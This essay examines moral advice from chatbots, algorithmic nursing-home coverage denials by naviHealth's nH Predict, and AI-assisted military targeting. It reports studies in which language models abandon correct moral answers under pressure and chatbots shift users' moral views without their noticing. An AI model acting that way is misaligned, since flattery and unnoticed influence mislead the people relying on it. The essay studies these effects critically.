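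Fileva accepts that high stakes can justify deference. But in the laptop case, who bears the risk depends on the advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells the man to keep his promise, he loses $100, but if it wrongly tells him to sell online, the mistake harms his uncle. He therefore needs better grounds for following advice that favours him.

Paulina Sliwa denies that moral deference is special. We would worry about an adult who needed someone else to say that burning cats for fun is wrong, but only because any adult should already know it. On controversial questions, relying on one person's word is doubtful in every field. Fileva asks which cases are left, if deference is suspect on both the obvious questions and the controversial ones. The laptop may be one of them. The man knows that promises matter and that money matters, and he is unsure how much weight each deserves here. It would be natural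 to ask a sensible friend, who has no $100 at stake. (He could also ask his uncle, who may not mind.)

Both defences depend on the man having some idea of how reliable the advisor is. He may have known his friend for twenty years, but he needs some other basis for trusting a chatbot.

### Who answers for the verdict?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person takes responsibility for it. They start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending the claim and acting accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot assert anything because it cannot be held responsible, and so cannot make such a commitment. Brandom gives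 the example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. Its squawk is a signal, like the reading on an instrument. According to Sparrow and Flenady, we seldom notice this "testimony gap" because a manufacturer, a regulator or someone else has usually vouched for the machine already.

A machine's output can still be evidence. Brandom allows that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that a person with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine simply because they have seen it work reliably over time. A hospital can vouch for a bleed detector on that basis. But nobody can count how often a chatbot's moral verdicts are correct, so it is hard to see who could vouch for them. A company could say it has tested its chatbot for dangerous or contradictory advice, but that is a much weaker assurance.

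The gap affects a chatbot's verdicts more than its reasons. If the chatbot points out that the uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop, the man can see that this matters without anyone vouching for it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai make the same point with a biologist whose colleague jokes that she has messed up her statistics. The joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake.

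If the man sells the laptop to someone else, he owes his uncle an explanation. He should be able to give a reason that he accepts himself, even if he first heard it from a chatbot, rather than just say that the chatbot told him to.

### The same dilemma, a different verdict

Researchers can test whether a chatbot contradicts itself even when no correct answer is known. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. They used one AI model to reword the stories without changing the underlying conflict, and asked four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about what one would expect from asking the same question twice.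 Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent, ranging from 17.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 30.2 per cent for Qwen.

Inconsistency puts a limit on accuracy. Let *f* be the share of dilemmas that receive different verdicts in two wordings. If the wordings describe the same facts and only one verdict is right, then at most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so

average accuracy over the two wordings ≤ 1 − *f*/2.

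With *f* at 0.243, the four models could not have been right more than about 88 per cent of the time, whatever the right answers are. The actual figure could be far lower, since a model that blamed the narrator in every story would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Some changes were minor, but across all the rewordings, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

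One narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence slightly increased the blame.

The way of asking mattered even more. When the prompt required a verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they received only the story, they did so in 9.2 per cent, and mostly offered support and practical advice. The second figure is rough because another model inferred the verdicts from these free-form answers, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop. Most people who consult a chatbot simply tell it their story, but someone who wants to know whether they are in the wrong should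 ask for a verdict.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to claims that experts or most people favour a particular answer: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models, Mistral-24B and two Qwen3 models. Under strong pressure, the models abandoned 37.1 per cent of their correct moral answers when pressed towards the wrong one, and corrected 36.8 per cent of their wrong answers when pressed towards the right one. They discriminated better on factual questions, abandoning 31.8 per cent of correct answers and correcting 40.2 per cent of wrong ones. However, before any pressure the models had matched the benchmark's answers on only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, no better than chance, and models that were guessing could hardly have distinguished helpful pressure from misleading pressure. The results do show that some models change their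 answers easily. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 per cent of its correct moral answers, compared with 13.1 per cent for GPT-4o.

All of these models are well behind today's best, so the rates may be out of date. But a user can't easily find out the rates for a new model, and can't tell from a single fluent answer that rewording the question would have reversed it. Dillion and colleagues reported in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. These ratings measure how good the advice seems, and people who need moral advice may not be able to reliably recognise the best of it.

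### Designing a moral advisor

Philosophers were proposing "artificial moral advisors" before chatbots became common. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) distinguishes several things a person might want help with: living up to their own values, working out what those values require in a particular case, and questioning whether the values are right. Its example is Flora, who is ordering lunch and cares about animals and the environment. She does not know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce.

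In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an advisor that would suit Flora. The user chooses the moral principles, and the system gathers the facts, applies the principles and warns the user about possible biases. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that this helps only people whose values are already right, and that users would be no better at moral judgement once they stopped using it. The first objection goes too far, since people with mediocre values can also do better with accurate facts, and the proposal lets experts rule out the worst principles in advance. A more serious difficulty is that principles conflict. The man with the laptop may have told his advisor that he believes in keeping promises and in making sensible use of his money. He is asking which matters more here, and the advisor cannot apply both principles without deciding that.

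Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. It would ask questions to test the user's beliefs against facts, logic and ethical standards, and leave the conclusion to the user. It might ask the man how he would feel if his uncle backed out after finding a cheaper laptop.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer this design and argue that a moral advisor should inspire its users rather than command them. They compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing to the window. An advisor that points to reasons lets users see them for themselves, so users keep what they have learned even if they later lose faith in the advisor. Asking questions does not guarantee this, because "are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a disguised command. Users must also take the advisor seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they just try to guess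 the expected answer.

Enoch's argument from risk applies here too. A Socratic assistant that lets the man talk himself into breaking his promise may give him useful practice in moral reasoning, but his uncle bears the harm. When the likely harm to someone else is serious, the assistant should say plainly what it finds wrong with the plan. The proposal also depends on people using the reasons an advisor gives them, and the experimental evidence that they do is mixed.

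### Do people follow the reasons or the verdict?

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants prewritten ChatGPT advice about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill one person to save several. Participants' judgments shifted towards the advice whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human. The advice came from an early chatbot, and few people ever face such dilemmas.

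In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The advice favoured either the selfish or the generous option, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1), but the advice was not significantly more persuasive when attributed to him.

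The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an advisor's track record matters. Participants gave a first answer to a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, set up to be either helpful or useless. When asked about teammates who were not doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. Participants then read advice on the dilemma that was attributed to the chatbot and identical in both groups, and answered again. They thought far less of the useless version, but there was no clear sign that it influenced them less. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points. That probably overstates the general effect of such advice, because Landes and colleagues had chosen two dilemmas on which such advice had already influenced answers in the first study.

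Selfish advice also moved answers further than generous advice did, by 22.2 points compared with 14.8. This may be partly because most people started near the generous end and had more room to move the other way. The result is still uncomfortable, because selfish advice calls for more caution.

In the third study, AdviceAI gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The version without reasons made a recommendation and then restated the dilemma. The absurd version warned that laptops can become sentient and cited a prophecy by squirrels. Advice without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and absurd reasons made them about 7 points more generous. Good reasons did not work significantly better than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and check only for obvious signs of trouble.

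That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect of reasons. The published averages imply that good reasons moved answers by about 10 points. The reasons were also fairly obvious, since someone deciding whether to take an extra $100 already knows that the money is useful. Reasons that gave people new information might have a larger effect.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, found much the same with 1,269 people and a sacrificial dilemma. Justifying the advice did not make participants accept it more readily, including when they believed it came from a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people treat chatbots much like other advisors, though chatbots are always available.

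*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports contrary evidence. Its 165 participants answered moral dilemmas aloud, some after hearing a synthetic voice they believed was an AI. On the critical dilemmas, the voice gave answers that most people reject. When it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, participants' answers came significantly closer to its own, almost as close as when six people posing as fellow participants all gave the unpopular answer. Perhaps reasons matter more when the advice is surprising. But the justifications were short and full of philosophical terms, so they may have impressed people without giving them anything to think about.

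### Changes that last

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

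The researchers measured each tendency separately with a method called process dissociation. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it does not, and both principles reject it. The method assumes that a person follows the utilitarian principle with probability *U*. If not, the person follows the rule against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts the act. The probability of rejecting the harmful act is then

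*U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* when the principles agree, and

(1 − *U*) × *D* when they conflict.

*U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the principles agree, minus the share they reject when the principles conflict. *D* is the second share divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the principles agree, and five of ten when they conflict, has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

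Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for and left the other tendency about the same. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in *D* and 0.98 in *U*, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some of this persistence may come from remembering their earlier answers.

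A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for effects beyond the dilemmas by asking participants to rate 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The stronger deontological tendency was associated with less support for nearly all of them, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and government surveillance. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. The low ratings, which only 26 people had given, had risen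 from 3.2 to 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain the changes because the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled this out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

### Changed or improved?

None of these experiments shows that a chatbot improved anyone's moral judgement, and even a large, lasting change may be for the worse. When rules and consequences conflicted, the two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues built pushed people in opposite directions, so they can hardly both have brought people closer to the truth.

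There is no agreed set of correct moral answers, but one sign that a person's judgment has improved is greater consistency. People who come to judge similar cases alike, and in line with principles they accept, have improved by their own standards, which is the kind of improvement O'Neill and colleagues discuss. Consistency is not enough, because a fanatic can be thoroughly consistent. Researchers have so far measured the consistency of chatbots' verdicts, but those experiments did not test whether chatbots make their users more consistent.

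A better judge also notices relevant facts that others miss. Landes and colleagues asked people whether AdviceAI had raised considerations they had not thought of, and the answers depended on which kind of advice they had read. But these were people's own reports, and a consideration can be new to someone without being relevant. An experimenter could instead hide an important fact in a long story and see whether people who had used the chatbot were more likely to mention it.

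Understanding is harder to measure, but Hills's account suggests testing whether someone who accepts that the uncle has a claim to the laptop can tell which changes to the story would remove that claim. The policy ratings that Lyu and colleagues collected come closest to testing new cases, but people whose deontological tendency had grown became less supportive of almost every proposal, which looks more like general reluctance than understanding.

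Later endorsement would be further evidence. The two-week follow-ups measured whether changes lasted, but people can endorse a change only if they know about it. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice its influence. If so, the lasting effect is a reason for concern.

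The companies that run chatbots are best placed to find out more. They could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that gives verdicts, one that asks questions, or no chatbot, and a month later have them judge new dilemmas without help. They could then tell the volunteers which principles the chatbot had argued for and ask whether they still stood by their answers.

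## An insurer's reviewers and a predicted discharge date

Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice can ignore the answer without penalty. Employees may be less free to ignore a machine's recommendations, because their managers can reward them for complying.

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages such stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. When naviHealth finds that a patient no longer qualifies for nursing-home care, the insurer stops paying, and the patient must leave, pay or appeal.

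### Frances Walter's claim

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT reconstructed the history of her claim in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage its members' nursing-home care.

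In naviHealth's process, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. nH Predict compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimates the length of the stay. For Walter the estimate was 16.6 days.

naviHealth's reviewers mentioned this figure repeatedly when they assessed whether she still met Medicare's conditions. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors, the doctors who make the final decision to refuse coverage, cited it again and asserted that she had recovered sufficiently. On the 17th day Security Health Plan stopped paying. According to that month's medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

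Walter appealed. While she waited, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Ross said in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?* that Walter eventually got the money back, but that only about 0.2 per cent of people in her position appeal and win.

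None of this proves that the medical director relied on the estimate. A doctor might reach a conclusion from the patient's notes and add the estimate as support. But Walter's notes supported the opposite conclusion, which makes it more likely that the estimate influenced the decision.

### A forecast on day 17

The estimate is most useful on the day a patient arrives, when it gives the family time to arrange home care or fit a ramp. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the estimate helped them understand what patients were likely to need. By day 17 it has lost most of its value, because someone can examine the patient instead.

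Suppose 60 per cent of patients with Walter's estimate are ready to leave by day 17. Suppose also that 5 per cent of those who are ready, and 70 per cent of those who are not, still cannot get to the toilet alone. The chance that a patient who cannot do so is ready to leave is

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10.

One line in the notes lowers the probability from 60 to 10 per cent, so a medical director who considers all the evidence will give the estimate very little weight.

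nH Predict also estimates the wrong thing. Medicare covers a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in a nursing home. The tool estimates how long similar people stayed, and some of them may have left because they could not afford to remain. As the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT, "Length of stay is not some biological variable." If insurers stop paying on the predicted date, many patients will leave on that date, and the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were well enough to go. naviHealth has published no study of how the tool performs in practice.

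### What UnitedHealth says about the tool

UnitedHealth has consistently maintained that doctors decide and that nH Predict is only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this position. It states that about 2,000 care coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is still medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set review dates for each stay.

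In principle, this arrangement favours the patient, since a single coordinator can approve a case but only a doctor can deny one. The choice of review date can still affect the result, even though the arrangement makes the tool seem to schedule reviews rather than recommend decisions. A patient reviewed on day 17 has to qualify again 13 days earlier than one reviewed on day 30.

The memorandum is also worded carefully. It says that medical directors have "never" relied on the tool to deny prior authorization, which is approval before a stay begins, but for stays already under way, like Walter's, it describes only what the company does now.

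### The 1 per cent target

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth's 2022 target for care coordinators was to keep patients' total days within 3 per cent of nH Predict's estimate. In 2023 the target fell to under 1 per cent. If the tool estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. One of them, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late.

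UnitedHealth replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If so, executives could reasonably use it to check whether stays were running long across the company, but it was a poor measure of a particular coordinator's work. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, individual stays differ from its estimates with a standard deviation of 8 days, and a coordinator has 27 patients with estimates of 17 days each. The estimates add up to 459 days, so the coordinator may go over by 4.6 days, but chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days. A coordinator who judged every case perfectly would still miss the target about 46 per cent of the time. Across 100,000 patients, chance would almost never push the total over the limit. Yet the target appeared in a document listing one employee's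 goals, and in a presentation with month-by-month results for a group of coordinators.

Under the target, extra days for one patient also left fewer for others. The nursing-home association LeadingAge described a patient with an estimated stay of 13.2 days and a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Those 16 days would use up the whole allowance for about 94 patients with estimates of 17 days, unless others left early.

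Some pressure to end stays is legitimate. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Many people would also rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A company may therefore want to know which coordinators extend every stay. But a target based only on the number of days doesn't distinguish necessary days from unnecessary ones.

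Walter's denial came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and years before the targets that STAT documented, so those targets don't explain it. A doctor cited the estimate against her anyway. Removing the targets would take away a bad incentive, but doctors could still give the estimate too much weight.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, a UnitedHealth affiliate, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family filed a proposed class action in Minnesota, alleging that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations.

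In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court can determine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what care anyone needed.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. These records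 could show whether the target was, as UnitedHealth says, a harmless company-wide figure. The court left for later the question of whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

The case is still far from a verdict. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September. The list shows no ruling on class certification. In September the court also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

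The 90 per cent error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict covers only denials that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of those denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably below 90 per cent. But a reversal rate that high is a good reason to review a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

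The March order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the tool and how much from hiring a company whose business was to cut the cost of such care.

### What a reviewer owes the patient

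A medical director who denies coverage owes the patient an individual review. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an assessment of their own need for physical therapy, and that Medicare claims handlers may not use unauthorised blanket rules to deny claims. The moral case for individual review is much like the arrestee's claim to a judge who will hear why he differs from others with the same score. A naviHealth training document told coordinators to ask nursing homes that resisted a discharge, "Why would this patient be any different?", which is a fair question if the coordinator is free to accept a good answer.

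In 2021 coordinators complained that a doctor kept overruling them. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A naviHealth manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaint and trained its doctors to read everything. If the supervisor was right, the doctor wronged patients even where the denials were correct, because nobody with the power to decide had considered their cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a more extreme allegation, that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, signed denials in batches at about one a second, too fast for the decisions to be their own.

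Care coordinators cannot deny coverage, so their duties are different. They owe the patient an accurate record, even if they expect the medical director to ignore it, because a judge may read it on appeal. They should approve or recommend more days when the patient qualifies. They should also tell the family how to appeal, which may do more good than anything else they can do. nH Predict predicted that Dolores Millam would need 15 days to recover from a broken leg. Her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. A five-minute explanation that gave a family a 30 per cent chance of recovering that much would be worth $12,000 to them on average.

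Some threats justify what a person does, as when a bank clerk hands over money at gunpoint. The threat of losing a job seldom justifies cutting off a sick person's care, but it can reduce the blame on a coordinator who goes along with the estimate. A coordinator with children to support and a caseload of 40 is less to blame than one who merely wants a bonus. Medical directors have less of an excuse, since only they can issue a denial. A doctor who believes a patient still qualifies should refuse to sign the denial.

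A coordinator might also argue that refusing would make no difference, because a more compliant colleague would take over. Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in 1973, using the example of George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons but knows that if he turns down a job developing them, a keener researcher will take it. The argument supports keeping a job more than it supports doing it badly. A coordinator who stays to protect patients has to protect some of them, and she loses that reason for staying if she meets the target every month by recommending denials she thinks are wrong.

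When objections inside the company fail, the next step is to report the problem outside it. This partly worked here, as the targets became public only after employees talked to journalists and internal documents came out. Most of those employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. A duty to risk their careers seems too demanding. But when patients face serious harm and managers have ignored a complaint, an employee who can safely report the problem ought to do so.

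### Many hands and one face

Developers built the model, executives chose the target, managers enforced it, coordinators entered the data and doctors signed the denials. Each can truthfully point to someone else whose part was necessary. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because several people may each partly meet the conditions for blame.

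One person's blame does not reduce another's, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide among everyone involved. If two people push a car off a cliff, each is to blame for the whole wreck. Likewise, an executive who sets a target knowing it will pressure staff to end needed care is no less to blame because a doctor then signs without reading. Those furthest from the patient may even be the most to blame, since they could have changed thousands of decisions by changing one rule.

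In practice, people tend to blame whoever is nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The operator's reputation suffers to protect the organisation and its machine, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Patients told Lynch, "You're going to cut me," and relatives screamed at her. She would explain that a doctor made the final decision. She had some power, but the families could not reach the people who had set her target.

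Two experiments from 2026 suggest how such a mismatch could arise. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, described earlier, participants whom the AI left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, but held the system's developer no more responsible. They could still reject that action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, perhaps because rejecting it could not save the drone.

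In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues studied how people divide responsibility when nobody knows which team member caused a mistake. Their four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, used scenarios in which a bank employee worked on loans with either an AI or another human and something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants rated the employee's responsibility on a 100-point scale, and in some versions imagined being the employee.

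Participants always assigned more responsibility to the employee when the teammate was an AI rather than a human, by 7 to 14 points. When they judged someone else's part in a serious lending failure, for example, the averages were 65.6 with an AI and 51.4 with a human. When they imagined their own part in a case of discrimination, the averages in the first study were 47.8 and 40.8. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the difference. The studies were not preregistered, and every scenario was hypothetical and set in a bank.

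The two results are compatible. People who work with an AI seem to take on more responsibility, and others assign them more, when they appear to have a choice, but they feel less responsible when the choice disappears. A care coordinator under a strict target may be in both positions at once, because outsiders can see the coordinator's formal power to approve care but not the penalty for using it. Neither experiment tested that combination. But mock jurors who judge a radiologist for overruling an AI also see only part of the situation. To judge an insurance reviewer fairly, a court should ask what would have happened to the reviewer for deciding otherwise.

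### Rules that require a doctor's judgement

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. When regulators announced the rules in April 2023, they contrasted this with "using an algorithm or software that doesn't account for an individual's circumstances". Insurers may still use a tool to predict the length of a stay. But regulators clarified in February 2024 that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage, so the insurer has to reassess the patient first. Had these rules applied in 2019, Walter's insurer would have needed more than a predicted stay of 16.6 days to justify ending coverage.

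California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further for the health plans it covers. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool a plan uses in these reviews must draw on the patient's own history, not only on group data. The Act probably does little for patients like Walter, even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, and it overrode most of the claims in the Lokken case.

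The main federal change in 2026 is that, since January, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization for treatment. Regulators had also proposed new safeguards for AI in these plans that would have started in 2026, but left them out of the final rule.

These rules mostly settle who must decide and on what basis. They do not guarantee the doctor enough time to read the file, and they do not stop insurers from rewarding staff for short stays. An insurer could meet the requirement for a doctor's decision with a hurried signature, and the doctor would then take the blame for errors they had little chance to catch.

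### What the employer owes its reviewers

A deployer that relies on human review has to make the review possible. One naviHealth coordinator had 27 patients on a typical day and 40 in a bad week, and told STAT that it was impossible to process them all properly. If a company has too few staff to review every stay on the predicted date, it should keep paying for each stay until someone has reviewed it, so that the company, not the patient, pays for the delay.

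Reviewers also need authority they can use without fear. naviHealth's coordinators had the formal power to approve more days, but former employees said managers questioned whether those who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. A better way to check for needless extensions would be to give a random sample of files to a second doctor, who sees neither the estimate nor the first decision, and count the approved stays that were too short as well as those that were too long. A coordinator whose extensions are supported by the second doctor's judgment has done the job well, however many days they add.

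Successful appeals should count in the same way. Gloria Bent won two appeals against naviHealth's attempts to end her husband's stay after brain surgery. A few days after winning the second, she received a third denial, which stood. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. An insurer that has just lost an appeal should have to show how the patient's condition has changed before it issues another denial.

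## A commander and a machine-made list of targets

Patients whom an insurer wrongly cuts off can appeal, and a few get their money back, but a missile strike can't be reversed. The decision-maker in this case is a military commander, and the decision-subjects are the people in or near the target, who usually do not know they are on a list.

### Where the human approval comes

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally each handled part of it. A targeting support system collects the information they use and nominates and ranks possible targets, but does not fire on them.

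The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff choose munitions. Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. That distinction matters little if most points of interest become targets.

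A commander approves each strike at the end of this process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate.

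Hegseth's assurance may be true, but it covers only the last step. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. A commander can reject any target on such a list, but she cannot easily see what the system left out or which sites it included for a bad reason. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval was enough to ensure control.

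US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is a day divided by a thousand, so it doesn't show how long any one officer had. Fifty teams working side by side would each have had 72 minutes per target. Much of the work on fixed targets also happens long before a war.

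### Lavender

Reports of much faster approvals had already come from Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. An internal check of a sample had reportedly found about 90 per cent of its identifications correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

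The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Even if Lavender is a database, any scores it gives people are recommendations if officers act on them. The important disagreement is over whether analysts actually examined each target, which outsiders cannot determine without the approval records.

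### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core duties still bind them as customary law. Lyngaas notes that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a military may use AI. An officer who relies on a machine therefore has the same duties as one who relies on a human analyst.

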